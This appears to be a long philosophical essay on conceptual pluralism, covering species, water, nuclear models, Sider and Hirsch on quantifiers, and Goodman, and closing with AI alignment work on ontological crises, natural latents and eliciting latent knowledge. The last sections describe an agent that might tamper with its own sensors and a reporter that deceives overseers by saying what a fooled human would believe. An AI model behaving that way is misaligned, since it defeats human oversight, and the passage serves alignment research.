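Biologists define "species" in several ways. They often define a species as a group whose members can breed with one another, but this doesn't work for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing. Other biologists define species by ancestry or by ecological role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that pluralists disagree about which classifications are legitimate. Some accept several definitions but insist that every species must be a complete branch of the tree of life, while Dupré also accepts culinary and medicinal kinds. He can do so without accepting every collection of things as a kind, because we can learn a lot about gold and about tigers, but little about the group of things that are either gold or tigers.

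This is a convincing case against a single best classification of living things. It is less clear that the classifications are rivals in the sense that interests pluralists about frameworks. The taxonomist can accept everything a fishmonger knows about trout and sharks. She can also define "fish" in her own terms, as all vertebrates except the branch that contains the four-limbed animals. This definition translates the fishmonger's word well enough, but it isn't a reduction in the sense Fodor attacked, because she wouldn't use the group it picks out in her own theory.

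### Is water H₂O?

Hasok Chang wants scientists to keep rival systems of practice going, and these include methods and aims as well as theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expects different systems to produce different valuable results, and he thinks scientists can also achieve things by combining them. In his book *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), he supports this view with the history of the claim that water is H₂O, which may seem the most settled fact in chemistry.

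In 1800, William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle passed an electric current through water. Hydrogen bubbled up at one wire and oxygen at the other. We now take this to show that electricity splits water into its parts, but this didn't explain why the two parts of a water particle would appear at separate wires, with nothing visible passing between them. Johann Ritter suggested instead that water is an element, and that hydrogen is water combined with negative electricity and oxygen is water combined with positive electricity. Chang argues that chemists at the time had no decisive evidence against this.

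For about half a century, chemists who agreed that water is a compound disagreed about its formula. Water contains eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. John Dalton took its formula to be HO, which makes an oxygen atom eight times as heavy as a hydrogen atom. If the formula is H₂O, an oxygen atom must be 16 times as heavy. Amedeo Avogadro favoured two hydrogen atoms because two litres of hydrogen combine with one litre of oxygen. But he had to assume that the particles of each gas are pairs of atoms, and many chemists saw no reason why two identical atoms should stick together. Chang describes several systems of atomic chemistry from this period, each useful for different problems.

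This history supports Chang's advice about how to do research, but it doesn't show that "Water is an element" and "Water is a compound" were both legitimate descriptions of water. Chemists later explained how charged particles move through the liquid, and Ritter's theory now looks false. The rivalry was an example of what the philosopher of biology Sandra Mitchell calls competitive pluralism, in which scientists pursue several theories until they find out which is right.

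Chang's case is stronger for present-day chemistry. In liquid water, H₂O molecules form constantly changing networks, and at room temperature about two in every billion have split into charged fragments. Without those fragments, pure water would barely conduct electricity. So "Water is H₂O" is a simplification that suits some purposes better than others. But chemists can state all these facts in one vocabulary, which suggests one complicated account of water rather than several irreducible ones.

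Chang's example of combining systems is satellite navigation. Engineers use Newton's mechanics to calculate orbits and Einstein's theories to correct the clocks, and the driver follows directions on a flat map. These descriptions can't all be literally true of space and time. But engineers know roughly how much error each simplification causes, because they take Einstein's theories to be the most accurate.

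### A drop and a set of shells

The hardest cases for anyone who wants a single description involve models that seem to contradict each other. Physicists have several models of the atomic nucleus, which consists of protons and neutrons. In the liquid-drop model, these particles stick to their neighbours like molecules in a drop of water. Let A be the total number of particles and Z the number of protons. The energy needed to pull the nucleus apart is then roughly

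B = aA − bA^(2/3) − cZ²/A^(1/3),

where a, b and c are constants that physicists fit to measurements. The first term reflects how strongly each particle attracts its neighbours. The second is a correction for particles on the surface, which have fewer neighbours, and the third is for protons, which repel one another. Physicists add further terms for quantum effects. In 1939, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used this model to explain nuclear fission, in which a nucleus stretches and splits as a drop can.

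The shell model, which Maria Goeppert Mayer and Hans Jensen developed in the late 1940s, explains something the liquid-drop model doesn't: why nuclei with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons are unusually stable. In the shell model, each particle moves almost independently through the nucleus and occupies an energy level. These levels come in groups called shells, and a nucleus is especially stable when its shells are full, as in lead-208, which has 82 protons and 126 neutrons.

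The objection to accepting both models is that they can't both be true of the same nucleus. In a liquid, the particles constantly jostle their neighbours, whereas in the shell model a particle can cross the nucleus almost undisturbed. We therefore seem to have to choose one model or treat the models as mere tools for making predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Margaret Morrison, who made this problem prominent, doubts that we can defend using many such models without regarding them as tools. Other philosophers think that the world itself is too complex or disorderly for one consistent account, and that the inconsistency will remain.

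The physics gives little support to that last view. Protons and neutrons are fermions, so no two protons can share a quantum state, and neither can two neutrons. In an undisturbed nucleus the low-energy states are full, so most collisions can't happen, because they would knock a particle into an occupied state. This is how particles that attract one another strongly can still move almost freely. In the 1950s, Aage Bohr and Ben Mottelson combined the two pictures in a model where particles occupy shells inside a nucleus that can change shape as a whole. Physicists still need simpler models because the behaviour of a heavy nucleus is very difficult to calculate from the forces between its particles, but that makes the models irreducible only in practice.

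The philosopher Michela Massimi thinks scientists can keep both models without treating them as mere tools. She thinks the objection assumes that a model is like a portrait, accurate only if the nucleus has the features it depicts. On her view, models from different scientific perspectives help scientists explore what is possible and draw conclusions they can check. Physicists can use the liquid-drop model to work out what would happen if a nucleus stretched, and the shell model to work out which nuclei would be most stable. Her view is still a form of realism, because what they learn about fission and stability is true of nuclei, and people working from other perspectives can assess it too.

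This explains well why physicists are right to use both models. But it removes the contradiction by no longer treating everything in each model as a claim about the nucleus, so it doesn't give pluralists two conflicting descriptions that are both correct. The models also still differ on some questions about the nucleus itself, such as how far a proton usually travels before it collides with something. On that question, the shell model is closer to the truth for a nucleus in its lowest energy state.

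## What makes one framework as good as another

Physicists can tell that the shell model describes a proton's path through a nucleus better than the liquid-drop model does, because they agree on what counts as a correct description. People who compare whole frameworks may not agree on what counts as correct. There are at least five standards for judging whether a framework is legitimate, or no worse than its rivals as a description of the world.

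| Standard | What disqualifies a framework | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal coherence | Its rules lead to a contradiction | Frege's theory of classes |
| Predictive success | Its users predict less well than others do | Astrology |
| Expressing the same facts | Its users can't state facts that others can | A language whose only words for temperature are "hot" and "cold" |
| Serving a purpose | It gets in the way of what its users want to do | Roman numerals, for long multiplication |
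| Matching the world's structure | Its words group things that don't belong together | A language with "grue" instead of "green" |

Coherence rules out very little, since even a well-plotted novel is coherent. It does rule out Frege's theory, which assumed that every condition picks out a class. The class of all classes that are not members of themselves would then be a member of itself if and only if it was not. But a contradiction need not ruin a whole framework. Sider (2007), in *NeoFregeanism and Quantifier Variance*, explains that Frege needed the faulty theory for only one step in deriving arithmetic, and that logicians can replace that theory with a consistent principle about when two collections have the same number of members.

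Predictive success rules out more frameworks. Physicists have found simple laws about mass and charge that predict much of what we observe, but as Sider (2013) notes in *Symposia on Writing the Book of the World*, nobody has found such laws about the signs of the zodiac. However, rival frameworks can make exactly the same predictions. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out that we can describe space-time as curved, or as flat but subject to forces that distort all our measuring instruments alike, and no measurement could support one description over the other.

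According to Hirsch's strong quantifier variance, languages are equally good if they can express the same facts. Hirsch and Warren hold that one language could be the best only if its speakers could express truth conditions that no other language could express. They consider any other advantage merely practical. For example, "47" is easier to multiply than "XLVII", but it is no more accurate.

Chang and Massimi give purposes a larger role in science, but being inconvenient for one purpose doesn't make a framework a worse description. The hardest choice is therefore between judging frameworks by whether they express the same facts and by whether they match the world's structure.

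### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the 1950s. In a simplified version, something is *grue* at a given time if it is green and the time is before 2100, or if it is blue and the time is 2100 or later. Something is *bleen* if it is blue before 2100 or green from then on. Every green emerald anyone has seen was also grue. But if emeralds stay grue, they will be blue in 2100.

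We can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue before 2100 and bleen from then on", and raise the same objection to "green".

People who speak this language need not make any false predictions. They can say that emeralds will change from grue to bleen in 2100, which is what we expect. They can also express every fact about colour that we can, so by that standard their language is as good as ours.

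Sider (2009), in *Ontological Realism*, finds this unbelievable. He imagines a world that is a solid block, red on one side of a plane and blue on the other. We could describe it truly by choosing any other plane and saying what lies on each side, but we would miss the division that is really there. Sider thinks inquirers have to find the right concepts as well as true sentences. The right concepts "carve nature at the joints", as "electron" does and "electron or dinner jacket" does not.

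As Sider (2014) points out in *Hirsch's Attack on Ontologese*, Hirsch agrees that some predicates are better than others. But Hirsch and Warren defend strong variance by applying to quantifiers the general idea that equivalent languages are equally good, which implies that "grue" is as good as "green". If "grue" is worse, equivalent languages are not always equally good, and Hirsch needs a reason to treat quantifiers differently from predicates. He could say that "green" is better only because it suits creatures like us. That is plausible for colour predicates, but much less so for predicates like "electron".

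### From predicates to "there is"

Sider calls his view *ontological realism*. His argument for it is roughly this.

1. Some predicates match the world's structure better than others.
2. Quantifiers can also match it better or worse.
3. If our best theories can't do without a notion, we have some reason to think that it matches the world's structure.
4. Every serious theory uses quantifiers.
5. So we have some reason to think that one meaning of "there is" matches the world's structure best.

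Suppose "Europe" is just a name for a certain region of the planet. Where that region lies does not depend on us, but we could easily have named a region that ended further east. Facts about Europe's borders therefore partly reflect our choice. Sider thinks that if Hirsch is right, facts about what exists also partly reflect our choice.

The grue example supports the first premise. The second is more controversial, because "green" picks out a way in which things are alike, whereas everything has existence in common. Sider replies that we should look for similarities between facts. The fact that something is human and the fact that something is in North America are alike, because each is a case of something being a certain way.

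In *Writing the Book of the World*, Sider also gives a bad rival to "there exists". He stipulates that "There schmexists a tiger" means that some predicate in his book expresses the property of being a tiger. "Schmexists" is clearly a poor guide to the world's structure. The example makes it reasonable to rank such expressions, but it doesn't show that a single one is best. The nihilist's and universalist's quantifiers are both much better than "schmexists", and they might be equally good.

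*What Counts as a 'Good' Metaphysical Language?* quotes the philosopher Irmak's summary of Sider's reasoning, which has the same gap. One step is that when different languages state true propositions, one of them must describe reality better. But objective similarities don't guarantee that one language is best. Two maps of a valley may be equally good even if other maps of it are worse.

Hirsch has suggested that his quantifier meanings are tied in this way, because they all match the world's structure. Sider can't object to ties in general, because he is willing to say that "and" and "or" both match the world's structure. Each can be defined using the other and "not" (for example, "p or q" can be defined as "not both not-p and not-q"), so it would be arbitrary to say that only one of them matches.

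He gives two reasons for not treating quantifiers in the same way. First, there are so many possible quantifier meanings that if all of them matched the world's structure, the world would be extremely complex. Second, some of these meanings are so bizarre that it is hard to believe they match the world's structure. Hirsch described a language whose speakers believe in *incars*, which are like cars except that they exist only inside garages. When you drive out, the incar ceases to exist and an *outcar* replaces it.

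These are good objections to the claim that all quantifier meanings are on a par. Hirsch could restrict the claim to the least arbitrary ones, such as the nihilist's and the universalist's. Sider answers that Hirsch would then lose his defence of common sense, since our everyday quantifier, which covers trout but not trout-turkeys, also looks arbitrary. But pluralists about frameworks don't have to defend common sense. They need only two equally good frameworks, and a tie between two quantifiers would not make the world extremely complex.

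### Can we do without quantifiers?

In *Reading the Book of the World*, Donaldson disputes the premise that our best theories can't do without quantifiers. He uses a language Quine designed, whose speakers make statements by combining predicates. They say "Rabbit!" instead of "There is a rabbit", and "Brown-and-also-rabbit!" instead of "There is a brown rabbit".

More complicated sentences need special symbols. The symbol ∆ removes the last gap in a predicate. "Eats" has two gaps, for the eater and for what it eats. "∆Eats" has one, and is true of anything that eats something. "∆∆Eats" has none, and is a complete sentence meaning that something eats something. Another symbol, ↑, adds a gap at the front, so "↑Brown" is true of a pair of things if the second is brown. We can then build up a sentence in stages:

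- "Eats & ↑Brown" is true of a pair if the first eats the second and the second is brown.
- "∆(Eats & ↑Brown)" is true of anything that eats something brown.
- "∆∆(Eats & ↑Brown)" says that something eats something brown.

With a few more symbols like these, Quine could translate every sentence of standard predicate logic that contains no names. Donaldson explains how to add names, and argues that we don't know whether theories with quantifiers are better than theories with ∆, so Sider's own test gives us no reason to think that quantifiers match the world's structure.

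Turner objects that ∆ is just an unfamiliar quantifier. Whether or not he is right, the new language doesn't end the dispute about how many things there are, because we can still use it to say that there are at least four things. The universalist will accept this claim about the three-simples world, and the nihilist will reject it. If Donaldson is right, Sider could ask which meaning of ∆ is best. In *Quality and Quantifiers*, Russell (2017) discusses the more radical view that quantification over objects is the wrong way to represent the world, and argues that people who think reality is ultimately qualitative should accept it.

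A more serious problem is that even if every theory needs a quantifier, it may not need any particular one. The nihilist and the universalist both reason with "there is" in the usual way, so the success of theories with quantifiers supports what the two have in common, not one view over the other. Similarly, anyone who measures length needs a unit, but this is no reason to think that metres describe nature better than feet do.

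Sider thinks the success of theories with quantifiers suggests that "there is" has one natural meaning, just as the success of particle physics suggests that "electron" stands for one natural kind, unlike "jade", which covers two minerals. But mineralogists can distinguish jadeite from nephrite by measuring their density. No measurement distinguishes a world with tables from one with only simples arranged tablewise, so our theories would be just as successful whether "there is" had one natural meaning or several. Sider could argue that one meaning makes for a simpler theory, which may be a good argument, but it relies on simplicity instead of indispensability.

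Another possibility is that something neutral underlies the different quantifiers, as Sider thinks it does for units of mass. He denies that grams describe nature better than pounds, and thinks that the world's structure contains relations such as "more massive than", from which we can recover any scale. He also has some sympathy for the idea that a more basic notion underlies quantifiers, names and predicates.

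Even if one quantifier meaning is the best, we might not be able to use it. Ordinary English speakers may mean something else by "there is", so Sider proposes that philosophers speak *Ontologese*, a language in which they stipulate that "there is" has the best meaning. Hirsch compares these philosophers to someone who moves to Israel and announces that he will speak the world's oldest language. If he then talks just like his neighbours, he is speaking Hebrew. Likewise, what philosophers mean depends on how they use their words, whatever they announce.

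Sider replies that scientists successfully set aside parts of a word's ordinary meaning. For example, they might agree not to assume that if one event is simultaneous with a second, and the second with a third, then the first is simultaneous with the third. He seems right about this, but physicists could revise the word because there was something for the revised word to stand for. Sider accepts that his proposal also depends on there being something for its revised words to stand for, so Ontologese can't help him show that there is a best meaning.

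### Goodman's many worlds

Goodman drew the opposite lesson from examples like "grue". He thought "green" is better mainly because people have long used it to make predictions, and he denied that the world has a ready-made structure for our terms to match. In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), he argued that many conflicting descriptions, or *versions*, are right.

Goodman's favourite example is that the earth stands still and also moves around the sun. In *Notes on the Well-Made World* (1984), he accepts that these truths conflict and that every statement follows from a contradiction, so he can't just accept them together. He thinks it doesn't help to say that the earth is at rest according to one system and moves according to another. The earth is flat according to some systems, but we can't infer its shape from that. We have to add that the systems are true, and then the contradiction returns.

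Goodman therefore concludes that the two versions are true in different worlds. These worlds are actual, not just possible. Each has its own space and time, so they are not far apart in space. A false version, such as one in which the earth rests on a tortoise, is not true in any of them.

The earth is at rest relative to Mount Everest and moves relative to the sun. Goodman asks what this could mean. If "The earth moves relative to the sun" means "If the sun is at rest, the earth moves", then we have to ask what the sun is at rest relative to, and so on forever. But we could instead describe how the distances between the earth, the sun and the stars change over time. The version in which the earth moves and the version in which it is at rest would agree about those distances.

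Goodman replies that distance also depends on the observer, and that no true version is compatible with all the others. The first point is correct, because in Einstein's theory, observers moving at different speeds measure different distances between the same events. But all observers moving at constant velocities calculate the same value for c²t² − x², where t and x are the time and distance each observer measures between the events and c is the speed of light, so physicists do have a description on which these observers agree.

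Goodman could answer that events and space-time are themselves products of a version. He thought there was no raw material underneath the versions, because any raw material would belong to some version too. This is a much bolder claim, and the example of the moving earth does not support it.

In another example, Goodman walks into a room and finds a stereo system. He has to distinguish the components from their surroundings and group them by function. A visitor who had spent his life in the jungle would not find a stereo there. Goodman concludes that finding involves a good deal of making. But the visitor could trip over the turntable without any concept of one. Goodman has shown that we need concepts to recognise things, but he hasn't shown that their existence depends on our concepts.

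Goodman thought a version is right only if it fits what it refers to, other versions, and our ways of organising things. Lilla (1984) reports the complaint that theories like this allow anyone to "create his own world and crawl into it". The complaint misdescribes what Goodman wanted. But if there is nothing beneath the versions, it is hard to see what the version with the tortoise fails to fit, except other versions, which its believers could also reject.

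### Boghossian's objections

In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), the philosopher Paul Boghossian objects to Goodman on the grounds that stars, mountains and dinosaurs existed before people did, so people can't have made them. Goodman's answer was that we make the stars by making a version that places them long before itself. This explains why our version includes the sentence "There were stars before there were people", but if that sentence is true, the stars didn't depend on us to exist.

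Boghossian also objects to Goodman's comparison between stars and constellations. People made the Great Dipper, in a sense, by grouping some stars, but they needed stars to group. If making something always means grouping other things, there must be something we didn't make, just as someone with a cookie cutter needs dough. Putnam could ask what the parts of the dough are, but this doesn't show that there is no dough.

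Other philosophers say that all facts are relative to a framework, and avoid talk of making worlds. Boghossian argues that this view leads to a regress.

1. Suppose that it is never simply a fact that there were dinosaurs. It is a fact only that, according to our framework, there were dinosaurs.
2. Is it simply a fact that, according to our framework, there were dinosaurs? If so, not all facts are relative to a framework.
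3. If not, the fact is only that, according to our framework, according to our framework, there were dinosaurs.
4. The same question arises again, and each answer adds another "according to our framework".

Nobody can state or understand a claim that is infinitely long. Relativists could stop at the second step and say that only facts about frameworks are absolute. But it would be strange if there were absolute facts about what people accept and none about dinosaurs.

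The regress is a strong argument against relativism about all facts, and Goodman himself used a similar argument when he rejected relative motion. But pluralists such as Hirsch escape it because they don't add "according to our framework" to anything. On Hirsch's view, the universalist's sentence "There are seven objects" is simply true, given what it means in her language, just as "Chips are cold" can be simply true when said in London, given what "chips" means there.

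Boghossian does not object to this. He compares Putnam's example to a party at which one guest counts eight people and another counts four couples. Both are right, and there is nothing relative about it. But couples are made up of people, whose existence both guests accept, and neither guest denies what the other says. The nihilist and the universalist at least seem to deny each other's claims, so the comparison works only if they mean different things by "object" or "there is".

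### Why pluralism does not mean that anything goes

We can still make mistakes within a framework we have chosen. In the three-simples world, a universalist who counts six objects has missed one, and a nihilist who counts four has counted one too many. Neither can correct the mistake by announcing a new framework, because the count was made under the old one.

Pluralists can also reject whole frameworks by any of the five standards. They could even accept Sider's standard, as long as two frameworks can tie for best. But they can't accept his further claim that one meaning of "there is" is better than all the others.

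Suppose someone believes the earth is a flat disc with the North Pole at its centre. On the usual map of such a disc, Sydney is more than 25,000 kilometres from Santiago, Chile. Airliners fly between the two cities in about 12 hours, so they would have to travel at about twice the speed of sound. The actual distance is about 11,000 kilometres, and the airliners fly at ordinary speeds. The flat-earther's framework therefore fails the test of prediction.

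A flat-earther might borrow Reichenbach's trick and say that aircraft, rulers and passengers all stretch as they travel south. If he works out the details carefully enough, he will predict the same flight times as everyone else. By Sider's standard, his description is still worse than ours, because it misrepresents the shape of space. If the standard is whether the two descriptions express the same facts, his may be as good as ours, but only because his sentence "The earth is flat" is now true exactly when we would say that the earth is round.

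## When one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

A person or machine can predict the world without putting the predictions into words. The internal model that each uses to predict and explain what it observes, called a world-model, may still sort things in an unusual way, so we can ask whether one world-model translates into another. This question is partly practical for people who design AI systems, because they may define a system's goal in terms of one ontology and the system may then adopt a different one.

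### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this situation an *ontological crisis*. Suppose programmers build an agent whose model of physics consists of moving atoms. They give it the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which they define by how the atoms move. The agent then switches to quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model. It is not obvious which states of the new model meet the goal.

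The programmers could have defined the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same whatever model it uses. But they care about the room, not the readings, and an agent with such a goal might tamper with its own sensors.

De Blanc instead built a map, φ, from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. If U gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state s is U(φ(s)). Where φ assigns probabilities to several old states, the agent averages their values, weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc chose φ, along with a second map in the opposite direction, so that each model could simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a state, predicting the effect of an action in the other model and translating back should give almost the same result as predicting the effect directly.

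In his test case, an agent's model contains a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five cells. A computer search produced this map:

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
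| 5 | 4 |

The agent therefore heads for the fifth cell, which seems right. But suppose its goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells. The map gives the new fourth cell a value of 1 and the new third cell a value of about a half. This is correct if the programmers wanted the agent one step from the right-hand end, but not if they wanted it two steps from the left. We can't tell from the two models which they meant.

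De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It looks for the best available map, even if none is good, so it doesn't establish when we can expect a good one.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, answer the question of when concepts can be translated for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions but explain their observations with different latent variables. Latent variables are quantities in a model that are not observed directly. Quine had argued that models with the same predictions can differ in this way, and Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can still be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's.

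Suppose a machine drops one ball into each of two boxes. The balls always have the same colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. Each ball also has its own random number painted on it. If we open the first box, we learn the colour of the second ball but nothing about its number.

Let X₁ be what we find in the first box and X₂ what we find in the second. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions on a latent, Λ:

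- *Mediation*: for anyone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: we can work out Λ from either observation alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*, and the balls' colour is an example. A latent that specifies only whether the balls are red meets only redundancy, because if they are not red, we can still learn that the second ball is green by finding a green ball in the first box. A latent that combines the colour with the first ball's number meets only mediation, because opening the second box doesn't reveal that number.

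The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, and that both their latents mediate. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant.

To prove the "if" part, suppose that Alice's latent is redundant.

1. Alice's latent equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), so these two are always equal. Bob makes the same predictions, so they are always equal in his model too.
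2. Fix any value of Bob's latent. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, because his latent mediates. So f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent.
3. Let p be the probability that f₁(X₁) has some particular value, such as red. Since f₂(X₂) is always the same, it also has probability p of being red. By independence, the probability that both are red is p × p. But they are always equal, so this probability is also just p.
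4. If p = p², then p is either 0 or 1. So once we fix Bob's latent, Alice's can have only one value.

The "only if" part assumes that Alice's latent is a function of every latent that Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing by observing it again, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant.

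We have to assume that Alice's latent mediates. A reader points out in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* that a latent with only one possible value is a function of any other variable, but doesn't explain anything.

The guarantee holds in one direction. If Bob's latent is the colour plus the first ball's number, we can work out Alice's latent from his, but not the reverse. Each latent is a function of the other only if both are natural.

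### The temperature of a gas

Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container. Take two small regions that are not too close together, and let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of the molecules in each. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either region alone, so temperature is very nearly redundant. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from the other, so temperature also mediates. Anyone who predicts the same observations and fully explains what the two regions have in common must therefore have a latent that approximately determines the temperature, even if they have never heard of temperature.

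For de Blanc's agent, this means that if its quantum model agrees with the old one about the two regions and explains why they are alike, the temperature can still be recovered, whether or not the new model includes atoms. But the theorem shows only that a suitable function exists, so someone still has to find it.

The theorem tolerates small errors in the two conditions, which matters because real examples rarely satisfy them exactly. Wentworth and Lorell measure these errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias could equally well be anything from "always tails" to "always heads". She tosses it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two results usually match, but they can differ if the coin is almost fair. Someone who sees only the second batch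 has about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

A translation of this kind preserves information but not ontology. The nihilist's variable for simples arranged chairwise and the universalist's variable for chairs are functions of each other, but this leaves open van Inwagen's question of whether there is a chair.

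### Two lights

Many observations have no natural latent. Suppose two lights are each on half the nights and match on 90% of nights. Then both are on for 45% of nights, both are off for 45%, and each is on alone for 5%.

Alice takes the first light as her latent and treats the second as an imperfect copy of it. Bob takes the second light as his latent and treats the first as the copy. Their predictions are identical, and both latents mediate. But neither is redundant, because we can't work out the state of one light for certain from the other. Someone who knows Bob's latent still has this much uncertainty about Alice's:

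−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Without Bob's latent, the uncertainty would be one bit, so his latent removes only slightly more than half of it.

Alice's and Bob's whole models are not untranslatable in the way Kuhn had in mind, because Alice's model also contains the second light and she understands Bob when he mentions it. The example still seems to have what pluralists want, since the predictions are the same and there is no exact translation between the latents. But if Alice means that the first light controls the second, we can test that by unscrewing the first bulb.

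A third agent might suppose that a hidden switch controls both lights, and that each light independently fails to match the switch about 5.3% of the time. This model also predicts that the lights will match each other on 90% of nights. Alice and Bob can't work out the switch's position even when they see both lights, because if the lights differ, the switch is equally likely to be on or off. This is a more serious failure of translation. It still doesn't follow that all three models are legitimate, because there might really be a switch.

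In August 2026, David Lorell published a computer-checked proof in *Redux* that if any latent is approximately natural, then so is some function of the two observations, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. This limits how much closer to natural a latent like the switch, which is not a function of the observations, can be than the best function of them. Other contributors soon reduced the factor to 96 and found that it can't be lower than 1.948. A factor of 96 is still large, since a total error of 0.01 bits could grow to 0.96 bits.

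### What the agents must already share

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is stricter than it sounds. *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* describes a cable that carries a message of a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the cable works and delivers the message as sent. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and whatever arrives is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of one in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Alice has an approximately natural latent consisting of the entire message, while Bob has one that contains nothing, because he thinks the two ends of the cable have nothing in common.

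Their latents therefore differ by a million bits, but by a standard measure their predictions are only about 50 bits apart. If Bob saw the first 50 bits arrive correctly, he would think the cable as likely to work as not. A commenter replied that this may be appropriate, because a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up their subject. That seems right, but it means we can't count on a translation between two agents just because a small amount of evidence would bring them into agreement. The theorem also doesn't cover an AI system that predicts much better than people do, except on topics where its predictions agree with theirs.

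Alice and Bob must also divide up the observations in the same way. Suppose Alice compares the first box of the ball machine with the second, while Bob compares the two balls' colours with their numbers. The colours don't help predict the numbers, so Bob has nothing to explain and needs no latent. He makes the same predictions about the balls as Alice, but her latent is not a function of his.

Defenders of incommensurability may reject these assumptions. Feyerabend certainly would, since he thought that a change of theory alters the meaning of every prediction. Kuhn would find it harder to reject them, because he accepted that rival astronomers could compare their predictions. A person and a machine that receive the same film don't have to agree about what it shows, because we could let X₁ be the pixels in the first minute and X₂ the pixels in the second. But the guarantee would then cover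 only what we can work out from either minute alone, and people care about many things that a camera doesn't reveal.

Some concepts also depend on whoever is using them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth attributed to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky the view that advanced AI systems will have ontologies fundamentally alien to ours, at least where it matters, and gave it a probability of about 10–20%. Wentworth argued that if human concepts don't translate into a system's ontology, nobody could reliably give it a goal stated in human terms. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in such a system, but that he expected larger differences in concepts that involve the system's own workings. For example, it might have no concept of being easy to understand, because nothing takes it any effort. The theorem gives no reason to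 doubt this, since how hard a person finds something is not among the observations that the person and the system share.

Real world-models also contain many latents, which may influence different observations. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* deals with such models. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, illustrate it with points on a plane that form four clusters, which in turn form two groups. A good model has a latent for the centre of each cluster and another for the centre of each group. In the ideal case, any single observation is enough to work out every latent that influences it, apart from noise specific to that observation. Given two ideal models, we can then work out any latent in one, together with all the latents of wider influence above it, from the corresponding collection in the other. The agreement between two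 natural latents is the special case in which one latent influences every observation.

When models fall short of this ideal, their latents may match only loosely. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) discusses a quantity that moves up or down at random, roughly as a share price does. If one analyst summarises its history by the price at noon each day and another by the price at three o'clock, no price in one summary has an exact counterpart in the other, but we can estimate each price fairly well from a few prices in the other summary. Such models can be approximately translated into each other, even though they are not two notations for one theory. This may be common.

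### A translation that a system doesn't use

Even if a translation exists, a trained system may not use it when it answers questions. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the system chooses a plan whose forecast looks good to people. But under some plans a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a fake picture of it. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The designers therefore want to train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

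The translation itself could be simple. Perhaps the predictor represents what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The reporter could find the diamond's coordinates and check which of these places they fall in. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that does this a *direct translator*. A *human simulator* instead answers with what a person who watched the film would believe.

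The designers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the right answer. In those cases, people's beliefs are true, so the two reporters give identical answers and score equally well. Their answers differ only when a thief fools the camera. The translator then answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator answers that it is still there. If people mislabel any training cases, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

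Penalising complexity during training may not favour the translator over the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, whereas the translator needs only a kind of dictionary, but that dictionary may be very long. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules and from molecules to diamonds. Each extra step makes the translator more complicated, while the simulator stays the same size.

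In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gave counterexamples to the main strategies. One strategy was to reward reporters whose answers vary even when the camera shows the same picture, because a simulator would give the same answer each time. But a simulator could pass this test by choosing at random among the possibilities a person would consider.

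*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In the paper's example, a system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check its answers about these measurements, but not its answers about whether the sun was shining. The theorem doesn't rule out that training on feedback about behaviour usually works, and it doesn't cover methods that look at what happens inside the system.

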